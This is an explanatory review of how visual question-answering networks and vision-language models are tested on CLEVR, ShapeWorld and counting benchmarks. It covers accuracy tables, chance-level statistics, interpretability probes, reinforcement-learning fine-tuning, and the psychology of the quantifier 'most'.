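Because CLEVR's questions come from templates, a network might learn the templates' phrasing along with the meanings. CLEVR-Humans keeps the images but replaces the questions with ones written by crowd workers, who were asked for questions that a smart robot would find hard. It has 18,000 questions for training and 7,000 each for validation and testing. Researchers test a CLEVR-trained model on this dataset before and after fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the new questions.

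| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| CNN+LSTM | 37.7 | 43.2 |
| Stacked attention | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| Module network, 18,000 programs | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC | 57.4 | 81.5 |

FiLM answered 97.7% of generated questions correctly but only 56.6% of human-written ones. Part of that drop was unavoidable, since no network can know a word that never occurred in its training. Perez and colleagues then fine-tuned only the part of FiLM that processes the question, leaving the image part unchanged. Accuracy rose by 19.3 points, so the existing image features must already have carried much of the information that the new questions required. Some of the gain may also have come from learning which answers tend to go with which questions, since the question-only LSTM improved by 9 points and can only have learned that.

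After fine-tuning, FiLM correctly gave the colour of "the matte object farthest to the right", although CLEVR has no superlatives. It answered "rubber", which is not a shape, when asked which shape would be the most common if all the cubes were gone. These two examples don't show how often the network gets such questions right. Hudson and Manning found that many of MAC's errors on CLEVR-Humans involved skills absent from its training, such as judging relative distances or handling negation. On CLEVR itself, most of its errors were counts that were off by one or wrong answers about heavily hidden objects.

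### One kind of statement at a time

CLEVR-Humans changes the vocabulary, phrasing and concepts all at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a wrong answer. In *How clever is the FiLM model, and how clever can it be?*, Kuhnle, Xie and Copestake (2018) isolated the concepts. They trained a new FiLM model on each kind of ShapeWorld statement, using 500,000 examples and 100,000 iterations for each. They kept the default CLEVR settings but used a small six-layer CNN, trained from scratch, for the images.

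In the table, "logical" statements join two existential ones with a connective, as in "There is a cyan square or a circle is green." Comparative statements, such as "The left circle is blue", pick out one of exactly two candidates, while superlative statements can pick from more than two. The two-object spatial set uses only left, right, above and below, in scenes with two shapes. The relational set adds distance, size, shade and sameness, in scenes with more shapes. Each cell gives validation accuracy and then test accuracy, in per cent. Kuhnle and colleagues trained the two baselines on only some of the sets.

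| Kind of statement | FiLM | CNN+LSTM | Stacked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential, one shape in the scene | 100.0 / 87.2 | – | – |
| Existential | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 81.1 | 100.0 / 99.7 |
| Logical | 99.9 / 98.9 | 79.7 / 62.2 | 76.5 / 58.4 |
| Number | 99.6 / 99.3 | 75.0 / 66.4 | 99.1 / 98.2 |
| Quantifier | 97.7 / 97.0 | 72.1 / 69.1 | 84.8 / 80.8 |
| Two-object spatial | 85.1 / 61.3 | 81.4 / 64.8 | 81.9 / 57.7 |
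| Relational | 50.6 / 51.0 | – | – |
| Comparative | 52.9 / 53.2 | – | – |
| Superlative | 50.8 / 50.2 | – | – |

The validation scenes resemble the training scenes, while the test scenes add the reserved object numbers and six withheld combinations, such as red squares. On existential statements, all three networks have perfect validation scores, but on the test set CNN+LSTM falls to 81.1% while the other two hardly change.

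FiLM itself does worse on the test set after training on scenes with a single shape. Kuhnle and colleagues suggest that such data are too easy. With no other objects in the scene, a network can memorise each coloured shape as a whole, so training does little to make it represent colour and shape separately. The same may apply to the two-object spatial set, where FiLM's lead over guessing shrinks from 35 points to 11.

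The baselines show which sets require more than a crude combination of image and text. CNN+LSTM judges existential statements in familiar scenes perfectly but scores only 72 to 80% on logical, number and quantifier statements. Stacked attention almost matches FiLM on numbers but does slightly worse than the simpler CNN+LSTM on logical statements. This is odd because each half of a logical statement is an existential statement, and stacked attention can judge those perfectly when they appear alone.

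The poor results on relational, comparative and superlative statements were surprising, since CLEVR is full of relational questions and FiLM answers nearly all of them correctly. According to Kuhnle and colleagues, the easier questions in CLEVR probably help a network learn the harder ones. In further experiments, they got FiLM to learn relational statements by adding simpler training examples.

### Learning curves, iterations and epochs

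In the 2018 experiments, FiLM mastered existential statements after about 10,000 iterations, as quickly as it did in scenes with only one shape. The validation accuracy curves for logical, number and quantifier statements resemble one another and come close to their final level at about 60,000 iterations. Kuhnle and colleagues take this to suggest that the three kinds are about equally hard for the network to learn. Accuracy on two-object spatial statements stayed near 75% for around 50,000 iterations, then climbed to 85% and was still rising when training stopped.

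Because of that plateau, a researcher who stopped at 50,000 iterations might have wrongly concluded that 75% was the network's limit. A network could also reach 75% using the position of one object alone. The match may be a coincidence, but it would be worth checking with a test set on which that shortcut fails.

Iteration counts from different studies are not directly comparable, because data sets differ in size. The conversion is

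epochs = iterations × batch size ÷ number of training examples

With batches of 64, one pass through 500,000 ShapeWorld examples takes about 7,800 iterations, and one pass through CLEVR takes about 10,900.

| Training run | Iterations | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeWorld, existential statements mastered | 10,000 | 1.3 |
| ShapeWorld, logical, number and quantifier near their final level | 60,000 | 7.7 |
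| ShapeWorld, full run | 100,000 | 12.8 |
| CLEVR, MAC level with the relation network's score | about 33,000 | 3 |
| CLEVR, MAC ahead of FiLM's score | about 66,000 | 6 |
| CLEVR, FiLM | up to 875,000 | 80 |
| CLEVR, relation network | 1,400,000 | 128 |

When FiLM had mastered existential statements, it had seen nearly three quarters of the training examples only once, so it can't have needed many repetitions. Its longest possible CLEVR run had almost nine times as many updates as the full ShapeWorld run. A flat curve for superlatives at 100,000 iterations therefore shows only that the network hadn't begun to learn them by then, and it might have learned them with more training.

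Even this conversion depends on what counts as one iteration. Santoro and colleagues trained the relation network on ten machines in parallel, each with a batch of 64. If every update combined all ten batches, 1.4 million iterations would amount to about 1,280 epochs, not 128. Hudson and Manning count a single batch per iteration and get 125.

The amount of training data affects accuracy, as does the number of passes. Hudson and Manning also trained several models on random subsets of CLEVR. With a tenth of the questions, or 70,000, MAC still reached 85.5%, but the other leading models, including FiLM, reached only 49 to 55%, little better than the question-only LSTM trained on the full set. FiLM's 97.7% therefore depended on hundreds of thousands of examples.

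### How far 50.8% and 52.9% are from guessing

Someone who guesses on 10,000 true-or-false items won't get exactly 5,000 right. The standard error, the typical size of the deviation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point

Guessing gives a score between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. FiLM's 50.8% on superlatives is 1.6 standard errors above 50%, and guessing would produce a deviation at least that large, in either direction, about one time in nine. FiLM scored 50.2% on the test set. There is no evidence here that the network learned anything about superlatives or, given its 50.6% on relational statements, about relations.

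On comparatives, by contrast, the score of 52.9% is almost six standard errors above 50%, and the test score is similar, at 53.2%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the effect is tiny. A network that could reliably answer 6% of the items and guessed the rest would score 53%. The network may also have learned nothing about "left" or "upper". The image-only network in Kuhnle's thesis reached 55% on a later version of these statements. A network that always answers "false" will also beat 50% if slightly more than half of the statements are false.

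The standard error covers only chance variation in which items are in the test set. It leaves out variation between training runs, which can be larger, as the five FiLM runs on CLEVR showed. Reporting the best of several validation checks can also inflate accuracy. Kuhnle and colleagues checked validation accuracy 28 times during each run and put the final value in their table. If they had reported the highest of the 28, a network that guessed at random at each check would typically have shown about 51%.

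A chance-level score is also weak evidence of what a network can represent. If the 2018 data contained wording cues like those in Kuhnle's later datasets, FiLM failed to pick up even these, which would suggest that the network never began to learn. In the thesis, with other settings and newly generated data, FiLM learned superlatives with 97% accuracy.

### Image features from photographs

The image-processing part of the network caused another failure. Many CLEVR models, including the standard version of FiLM, use ResNet-101, a large CNN already trained to classify photographs. When Kuhnle and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet, FiLM reached only 65 to 70% accuracy on existential statements after 100,000 iterations, whether or not they let the ResNet continue to learn. With the small CNN trained from scratch, FiLM scored 100%.

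They found this surprising, since the two options do equally well on CLEVR, and they give no explanation. Resolution may be part of the cause. The ResNet features that FiLM uses on CLEVR reduce a 224-pixel image to a 14 by 14 grid. The same reduction would leave a 64-pixel ShapeWorld image with a 4 by 4 grid, unless the experimenter enlarged the image first. Features learned from photographs may also depend on texture, which flat coloured shapes don't have. A researcher who had tried only the pretrained version might have reported that FiLM can't learn "There is a red square."

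### When the same model gets different scores

Kuhnle's 2020 thesis compares FiLM with several other designs on both benchmarks. His "unified settings" give all the models nearly the same image processing, question processing and final classifier, so that they differ mainly in how they combine image and question. For CLEVR, he also trained each model with its original settings, as far as the publications and available code allowed.

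FiLM with its original settings reached about 96%, in line with the published result. The relation network, at 95.5% in the original publication, did no better than the CNN+LSTM baseline, which got 56 to 58%. This isn't a refutation. Kuhnle trained for at most 300,000 iterations, about a fifth of the original number, and he had to reconstruct some of the models without their authors' code. Stacked attention varied the most:

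| Stacked attention on CLEVR | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, 2016 | 68.5 |
| Santoro and colleagues, retuned and trained from pixels | 76.6 |
| Kuhnle, original settings, pretrained features | below 56 |
| Kuhnle, original settings, raw images | 66 |
| Kuhnle, unified settings, pretrained features | 83 to 88 |
| Kuhnle, unified settings, raw images | 74 |

This model's accuracy varied by about 30 points, although the way it combines image and question stayed nearly the same. Kuhnle suspects that some of the improvement under unified settings came from batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. FiLM's accuracy fell under these settings, from about 96% to 88% with pretrained features and 84% with raw images. One of the changes was to cut the network that processes its questions from 4,096 units to 512.

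The ShapeWorld results conflict most clearly on logical statements. FiLM scored 99.9% on them in 2018, but in the thesis, FiLM and the other newer designs all ended at 73 to 74%, and CNN+LSTM at 69%. Accuracy on existential statements on their own was still about 97%.

FiLM was right on 99% of the logical statements that mentioned only colours, but on 58% of those that mentioned only shapes. On single existential statements, it was right on 100% and 95% respectively. So the network could recognise shapes fairly well when it had one description to check, but largely lost that ability when it had two.

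Accuracy also varied by connective. It was 79 to 81% for "and", 73 to 77% for "or" and "if", and 64 to 65% for "if and only if", except for CNN+LSTM, which got 61% on "if and only if". This order is consistent with a network that can often check only one half of a statement. One false half makes an "and" statement false, and one true half makes an "or" statement true. One half can sometimes settle an "if" statement too, but it never settles "if and only if". Kuhnle concludes that all the models quickly find an equally effective and equally imperfect heuristic.

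The reason the 2018 network did so much better is less clear. Kuhnle names two likely reasons. The 2018 network used different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), and its data came from an older version of the ShapeWorld generator, which structured the data slightly differently. He adds that changes in the distribution of the training data can matter as much as the settings. Overlapping shapes, which the thesis data allowed and the main 2018 data did not, explain little of the gap, since removing them improved accuracy on logical statements by at most 3 to 4 points. Training length doesn't explain the gap, because the 2018 network was close to perfect by 60,000 iterations and the later ones had 100,000.

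Because the settings and the data changed together, the two sets of results can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require training the original FiLM on the later data and the unified version on the earlier data.

Kuhnle advises reading his scores against other experiments with the same setup, not as absolute benchmark results. Using the same setup is essential because even the order of difficulty changed between the two studies. In 2018, FiLM learned logical and quantifier statements easily but learned nothing about superlatives. In the thesis, its scores on superlatives were among its best, well above those on quantifiers and even further above those on logical statements.

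## Testing whether a model counts

A right answer to "How many red cubes are there?" can come from an exact count, a rough estimate or a guess based on the wording. A single accuracy figure for counting questions doesn't separate these cases. Researchers have therefore looked at how accuracy changes with the number of objects to be counted, and at how accurate models are when that number is larger than any in training.

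### Counting and comparing on CLEVR

On CLEVR's counting questions, CNN+LSTM, the simplest 2016 network that used the image, scored only two points higher than the text-only LSTM, which got 42%. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that CNN+LSTM's image features, which were averaged over the whole picture, contained little information relevant to counting. Stacked attention, which used separate features for each location in the image, reached 52%.

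Attention returns a weighted average. The average of two identical red cubes is the same as the average of three, so averaging loses the number unless an earlier layer has recorded it.

The 10-point lead over the text-only LSTM also disappeared on harder questions. None of the 2016 networks beat the LSTM on counting questions that joined two conditions with "and". They also failed to beat it on chains of spatial relations, once Johnson and colleagues had removed the questions that a network could answer from one half of the image.

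The relation network, FiLM and MAC later got 90 to 97% of the counting questions right, but counting was still the weakest of the five question types for each. Since large counts are rare in CLEVR, a network could also miscount most sets of seven or eight objects and lose little accuracy.

In 2016, stacked attention beat the LSTM on CLEVR questions that compared two counts using "more" or "fewer", but no network beat the LSTM on "equal". Rough estimates would produce this pattern, since they are often enough to tell which set is larger, while judging equality requires exact counts. FiLM and MAC later scored about two points higher on comparing numbers than on counting, which is unsurprising because a comparison has only two possible answers and can come out right even if one count is off by one.

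### Accuracy by number and modifier

Kuhnle broke accuracy down further using ShapeWorld's number statements, such as "At most four red shapes are squares". He trained each network three times, for 200,000 iterations (about 26 epochs) each time, and averaged the results. FiLM, the relation network and the multimodal core all reached 89 to 90%, stacked attention was about 6 points lower, and CNN+LSTM reached 72%. The multimodal core resembles a relation network but processes image locations individually instead of in pairs.

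The table gives accuracy in per cent for statements with each modifier and each number.

| Statement contains | CNN+LSTM | Stacked attention | Relation network | Multimodal core | FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| less than | 78 | 87 | 93 | 91 | 93 |
| at most | 81 | 89 | 94 | 92 | 94 |
| exactly | 64 | 76 | 86 | 83 | 86 |
| not | 70 | 81 | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| at least | 77 | 85 | 92 | 90 | 93 |
| more than | 76 | 85 | 91 | 89 | 91 |
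| zero | 80 | 89 | 94 | 92 | 93 |
| one | 73 | 83 | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| two | 69 | 81 | 90 | 87 | 89 |
| three | 73 | 82 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| four | 75 | 83 | 91 | 89 | 91 |
| five | 75 | 85 | 92 | 91 | 91 |

The networks differ in overall accuracy, but nearly the same statements are hard for all of them. "Zero" is the easiest number, but accuracy on it is little evidence of counting, because "More than zero squares are red" is equivalent to an existential statement. "Two" is the hardest, and for every network except FiLM, "five" is the easiest after "zero".

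That order is odd if the networks estimate, because estimates usually get worse as the number grows. The choice of scenes probably explains it. Few scenes contain five red squares, so when a statement about five is false, the actual number may often be much lower, and even a crude estimate is enough to reject the statement. When a statement about two is false, the actual number is more often one or three, which takes a finer estimate to rule out. Breaking down accuracy by the number in the sentence therefore can't replace breaking it down by the number of objects in the scene.

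"Exactly" is the hardest modifier for all five networks. A simple example shows why this would happen to any network that estimates. Suppose its estimate is right 70% of the time, one too low 15% of the time and one too high 15% of the time. It then judges statements about red squares correctly at these rates:

| Red squares in the scene | "Exactly three squares are red" | "At most three squares are red" |
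|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 85% |
| 4 | 85% | 85% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

If a scene has three red squares, "exactly three squares are red" and "at most three squares are red" are both true. The network wrongly rejects the first if it miscounts in either direction, but it rejects the second only if it overcounts. Suppose that half the statements are true and that all scenes lie close to the bound. True "exactly three" statements then come with three red squares and false ones with two or four, while true "at most three" statements come with two or three and false ones with four or five. The network would score 77.5% on "exactly" and 92.5% on "at most", even though it has no special trouble with the word "exactly".

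FiLM's scores, 86% and 94%, differ in the same direction. But this estimator can't explain why the networks scored 3 to 6 points higher with "not" than with "exactly". "Not three squares are red" is true whenever "Exactly three squares are red" is false, so the two should be equally hard on the same scenes. The generator may have paired the two modifiers with different scenes.

Kuhnle also generated a version in which "exactly" is the only modifier, and accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. Most of this drop probably comes from losing the easier statements, since the three best networks had scored only 83 to 86% on "exactly" in the mixed version. He concludes that precise counting is harder for these networks than the approximate counting that is enough for many of the other statements.

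None of this makes 90% a ceiling for FiLM, which judged number statements almost perfectly in the 2018 experiments.

### Past the largest number in training

A network that has seen only small numbers could have learned each one as a separate case. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* with a small VLM that they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly which numbers it had seen. It had a two-layer image encoder and a two-layer language model. The images were Go boards, which are grids of 19 by 19 points, and the model had to give the number of black stones. The boards also held white stones as distractors, up to 30 more or fewer than the black ones, so the total area covered by stones was a poor guide to the answer.

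The language model first learned to count a target character in strings of 361 characters, with up to 99 targets. Then the whole model learned to count up to 49 stones on a board, while the text training continued. It could therefore write "75" in answer to a counting question, but it had never seen a board with 75 stones. The test boards had up to 120 stones.

The model counted perfectly up to 99 in text, but its accuracy collapsed at 100. It counted stones in images perfectly up to 49, but its accuracy fell to 0% at 50. Both failures came at the edge of the training range, and failures this sudden suggest that the model had stored a list of cases rather than estimating. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the model had no general rule for counting in text. It therefore had no such rule to carry over to images.

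They then asked where the failure happens. The image encoder might not distinguish the individual stones, the language model might lose the quantity, or the language model might retain the quantity but be unable to express it as a number word.

To check the encoder, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values, to detect whether each patch of the image contained a black stone. The sum of its detections was correct up to 120 stones, even though its training boards had at most 49. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each stone was the size of one patch, which makes it easy to detect, and the researchers' formula, not the network, added up the detections. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) object to earlier probing studies on similar grounds. They write that with images this simple, a probe can exceed 99% accuracy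 before the model has processed the input.

Pang and colleagues also intervened in the network, masking between one and five of the patch vectors that the probe had marked as stones on boards within the training range. The model's answer dropped by exactly the number masked. This is better evidence because it shows that the answer depended on the individual stones. The final number alone can't show that, because a model can produce a correct number without detecting the objects, as Owusu and Sheshappanavar warn in their survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026).

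To test whether the language model keeps track of the quantity, Pang and colleagues trained it to judge whether a board and a string contained the same number of targets. Accuracy stayed above 70% on boards with 50 to 99 stones and fell to chance (50%) on boards with 100 or more. (The paper's introduction gives a correct comparison at 110 as an example, which doesn't fit these results.) So the model had some information about quantities that it couldn't name. A rough estimate might be enough for 70%, depending on how much the unequal pairs differed.

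Pang and colleagues attribute the failure to the remaining step, turning a quantity into a number word. Above 49 stones, the model's wrong answers clustered at 49 and at small numbers such as 5 and 6, rather than around the true number, or the model gave no answer. The researchers also examined the model's attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the input. In about 74% of cases, the heads needed for counting stones didn't overlap with those needed for counting characters. They conclude that the model represents quantity separately for images and text, and that more data alone won't connect the two.

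That conclusion rests mainly on a very small model, so the researchers repeated parts of the study with Qwen3-VL-32B, a large pretrained VLM from Alibaba. On boards of 6 by 6 points, its accuracy began to fall above five stones and was close to zero at 15. A probe could still recover the number of stones from most of the model's layers. The model's errors on the boards were widely spread, as one would expect from estimates, whereas its errors in text were mostly off by one.

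The same model counts better in other images than on Go boards. In *SITUATE*, Peinl, Tischler and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B on rendered 3D scenes of cubes, spheres, cones and cylinders around a table, with the same number of questions for each answer from 0 to 15. A model that failed on everything from eight upwards could score at most 50%, but Qwen3-VL-32B scored 79.2%. Go boards may be harder because they pack small, identical stones tightly together among distractors. Any claim about how high a VLM can count therefore needs to specify the images.

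### Number, size and arrangement

In most pictures, more objects also cover more area and take up more space. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these cues in 10,800 synthetic images of apples, butterflies and human figures. Each image contains 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 objects.

In the baseline images, every object covers 50 by 50 pixels, so the total area grows with the number of objects. In another version, the total area stays at 250,000 pixels, so a single object covers 500 by 500 pixels and a hundred objects cover 50 by 50 each. A third version keeps the objects within an outline of roughly constant length, so larger numbers look more crowded. The other three versions reuse the baseline positions and sizes but replace the objects with plain silhouettes, coloured dots or grey dots.

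Fu and colleagues had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, choose from a list of possible answers. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Four models did well overall: Qwen3-VL-8B (84.0%), Qwen3-VL-4B (77.7%), InternVL3-8B (77.2%) and LLaVA-OneVision (71.3%). The other three, CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3-1B, are older or smaller and scored between 16 and 27%. The table gives each group's average accuracy in per cent.

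| Images | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.8 | 20.2 |
| Constant total area | 79.1 | 32.2 |
| Constant outline | 77.7 | 20.9 |
| Silhouettes | 72.1 | 18.2 |
| Coloured dots | 77.7 | 17.2 |
| Grey dots | 80.9 | 17.8 |

The stronger models' accuracy rose slightly when total area stayed constant, though it should have fallen sharply if they had been judging number by area. Crowding made no significant difference. This is good evidence against reliance on area, at least for these four models, but it doesn't show that they count exactly.

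Their accuracy fell as the number of objects rose, from 94.9% for one to four objects to 85.6% for 5 to 20 and 52.2% for 20 to 100. Above 50, all the models tended to answer too low. People are also nearly perfect up to about four objects, which they recognise at a glance (an ability called subitizing), and less precise beyond that. The models' decline looks similar, but testing whether errors depend on the ratio of two quantities needs closer comparisons, like those in Kuhnle and Copestake's experiment on "most".

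Multiple choice also makes large numbers easier than free counting does. Between 18 and 100, each value is at least a third larger than the one before, so a model doesn't need to tell 73 from 74 to be right. With options this widely spaced, a score of 52% suggests that the model's estimates are rather poor or consistently too low.

Like Pang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues found with probes that information about number is already present in the early layers of the image encoder. They link the differences between models mainly to the language part, but note that this evidence is only correlational. Another problem is that they trained the probes on the coloured dots, which are all the same size, so the coloured area grows with the number. A probe that reads the average over all patches could be detecting that area rather than the number.

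### How the number reaches the answer

Che and colleagues stayed with small numbers, from one to ten, and asked three open-weight models to answer with a number only. The images showed black dots, coloured polygons or photorealistic objects that an image generator had produced. These are the models' accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Black dots | Polygons | Photorealistic objects |
|---|---|---|---|
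| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1 | 53.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.2 | 70.3 | 88.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24.1 | 33.3 | 54.3 |

Two of the models did best on the realistic pictures, even though black dots on a white background should be the easiest objects to tell apart. Che and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data. A pretrained model's poor score on plain synthetic shapes may therefore reflect unfamiliar images as well as poor counting. On the dots, Qwen2.5-VL gave the exact count 76% of the time and was off by at most one 96% of the time, much like the noisy estimator in the example above.

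To trace the number through this model, they used pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They recorded the model's internal values for the five-dot image, then ran the model on the three-dot image and replaced some of its values with the recorded ones. If the answer changed from 3 to 5, the replaced values must have carried the number.

Replacing the values at the image positions changed the answer up to about layer 15 of 28. After that, their influence dropped sharply, and the answer depended increasingly on the last position of the prompt. Applying the same method to single attention heads identified 43 of 784 as important for counting. Some of these heads draw on the image directly, while others, in later layers, collect information that earlier heads have passed on.

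Unlike a probe, this method shows which values the model uses. It doesn't show whether the model reached "five" by counting exactly or estimating well, because the model would pass on either result in the same way. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's internal states, images with one to four dots form separate clusters, while those with more dots increasingly overlap. This suggests that the model represents small numbers distinctly and larger ones only approximately.

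### Training on synthetic counting questions

A program that draws the scenes can also produce unlimited training questions with known answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the given answer, sometimes along with example reasoning. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers of its own to each question, and a program checks them. The common method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares each answer's reward r with the average for its group:

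advantage = (r − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If three of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right answer therefore gets an advantage of about 1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward depends only on the final number and the format, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer reached by careful counting.

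In February 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues released R1-V, which applies this kind of training to CLEVR counting questions. They tested it on part of Super-CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with vehicles in place of blocks. According to Ecosyste.ms' *R1-V*, a copy of the project's own description, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 82.5% after 100 training steps, which took half an hour and cost $2.62. The test set's name, SuperClevr-200, suggests it has just 200 questions, but even then a gain of 34.5 points is far too large to be luck. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did better than supervised fine-tuning outside the training distribution but sometimes did worse within it.

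In *Reason-RFT*, Tan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in more detail. They trained two sizes of Qwen2-VL on 35,000 questions from CLEVR-Math, which asks for sums and differences of counts in CLEVR-style scenes. They then tested the models on 1,000 new CLEVR-Math questions and, to measure performance outside the training distribution, on 1,000 questions from Super-CLEVR. The combined method is supervised training on example reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. Accuracies are in per cent.

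| Training | 2B, CLEVR-Math | 2B, Super-CLEVR | 7B, CLEVR-Math | 7B, Super-CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 32.0 | 98.6 | 42.1 |
| Supervised, answers only | 96.2 | 39.2 | 95.0 | 33.9 |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 85.5 | 46.5 | 87.3 | 42.4 |
| Reinforcement only | 98.4 | 44.8 | 99.4 | 53.0 |
| Combined | 96.8 | 51.2 | 95.6 | 51.0 |

Before this training, the larger model already answered 98.6% of the CLEVR-Math questions correctly, but only 42.1% of the Super-CLEVR ones. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on CLEVR-style images and still do poorly on somewhat different ones. Supervised training on answers alone made the larger model worse on both sets, while reinforcement learning improved it on both.

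Super-CLEVR's scenes differ from those in the training data, and some of its questions mix addition and subtraction, which the training questions never did. On question types that occurred in training, reinforcement learning alone raised the larger model's score from 54.5% to 63.6%. On mixed questions it reached 21.2%, compared with 33.6% for supervised training with reasoning and 35.6% for the combined method. Reinforcement learning seems to have mainly helped the model with unfamiliar scenes, while the written examples seem to have helped it combine steps in new ways.

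These results aren't directly comparable with R1-V's 82.5%, since CLEVR-Math adds arithmetic to counting, but they support the finding that reinforcement learning carries over better to new scenes. Still, a model that gets over a third of familiar question types wrong in new scenes hasn't learned to count reliably.

Supervised training on synthetic scenes has had mixed effects on counting in photographs. Peinl and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for one epoch on about 23,000 questions about their table scenes. When the training answers covered the scene one location at a time, accuracy rose from 36.3 to 50.3% on their own test but fell from 51.8 to 35.6% on PixMo-Count, a set of photographs. When the training answers were short, accuracy fell from 36.3 to 29.5% on their own test and rose from 51.8 to 54.4% on the photographs, a gain small enough to be chance on a test of about 530 questions.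 Only training on a mixture of synthetic scenes and photographs improved accuracy on both tests, to 52.7 and 60.0%.

Strangely, training on short answers lowered accuracy on the same kind of scene. Part of the reason may be that the training set has 3,100 questions for each answer from 0 to 5 but fewer than 500 for each from 10 to 15, while the test has the same number for every answer.

Che and colleagues had more success with the same model and just 8,000 images of dots and polygons. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on PixMo-Count from 58.8 to 61.7%, about the same gain as Peinl and colleagues got with short answers. Accuracy reached 64.2% when they also trained the model to attend to the objects and sharpened the attention of the heads they had identified as important for counting. On the photorealistic images, accuracy went from 73.5 to 84.8%. Simple synthetic images can therefore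 improve counting on other kinds of images, but the gain depends on the training method and is much smaller on real photographs.

### Familiar objects and newer models

Unlike networks trained only on ShapeWorld, pretrained models have learned how many legs a dog usually has, so they can answer a question about a dog's legs without counting them. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of realistic images. One image in each pair is normal, and the other shows an unusual number of some part, such as four ears on a rabbit. They tested 16 models, including two proprietary ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%.

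In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Miscounting alone would have spread the errors over other numbers too. Replacing the name of the animal or object in the question with a general word made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised it from the image. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had been altered.

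Missing parts misled the models more than added ones. The models gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of the pictures with parts removed and 22 to 36% of those with parts added. Accuracy on the altered pictures also fell as the count rose, from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more, so prior knowledge isn't the only difficulty.

CLEVR and ShapeWorld have an advantage as tests of counting because their random coloured shapes have no usual number. For the same reason, a high score on them doesn't guarantee that a model will count things that do have a usual number. In a comparison of 16 models, Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. The open-weight Gemma-4-31B reached 64.6% on the altered pictures.

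Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with reasoning turned off. In a separate test with four open-weight models, turning it on raised accuracy on the altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. They didn't try this with the two proprietary models. Neither of those is among the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 would count, especially with reasoning turned on.

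## Testing quantifiers such as "most"

"Most squares are red" is true if there are more red squares than squares of other colors. A network can judge this without knowing either number exactly, so one that counts badly could still be good at "most" if it can tell which group is larger.

### Comparing estimates or pairing objects

The truth condition of "most" suggests one procedure: estimate the number of red squares and the number of other squares, then check which estimate is larger. But numbers aren't necessary. One can also pair each red square with a square of another colour until one kind runs out. If the leftover squares are red, most squares are red. In terms of sets:

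most(A, B): every member of A − B has its own partner in A ∩ B, and at least one member of A ∩ B has no partner

For any finite scene, this condition holds exactly when |A ∩ B| > |A − B|, so an ordinary accuracy score can't show which procedure a network uses. But the two procedures fail on different scenes.

Estimates fail when the two numbers are close relative to their size. The usual model of the approximate number system treats an estimate of n objects as a random value centred on n, with a standard deviation of w × n. Comparing estimates of n₁ and n₂ objects then gives the right answer with probability

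Φ(|n₁ − n₂| ÷ (w × √(n₁² + n₂²)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For instance, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. Doubling both numbers leaves the result unchanged, so only their ratio matters, which is Weber's law. With w = 0.14, accuracy is almost 100% at a ratio of 1:2, 92% at 3:4 and 75% at 7:8. That matches typical adults, whose Weber fraction is 8 ÷ 7, or about 1.14.

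Pairing fails when suitable partners are far apart, so it should be easy if every red square has a blue neighbour and hard if all the red squares are on one side of the image and all the blue ones on the other. Such clustering should have little effect on estimates. An experimenter can vary the ratio and the arrangement independently to see which affects accuracy.

### The experiment with people

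Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues (2009), in *The Meaning of 'Most'*, used this method to study how adults understand the word. They showed people yellow and blue dots for 200 milliseconds, too briefly to count them, and asked whether "Most of the dots are yellow" was true. Some displays put yellow and blue dots side by side in columns, so that dots without a partner stood out. Others made partners hard to find. If people judged the sentence by pairing the dots, they should have done better when partners were obvious.

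Pietroski and colleagues found no evidence of pairing and clear evidence that people compared estimates. According to Kuhnle and Copestake, people did so even in displays where another strategy would have worked better.

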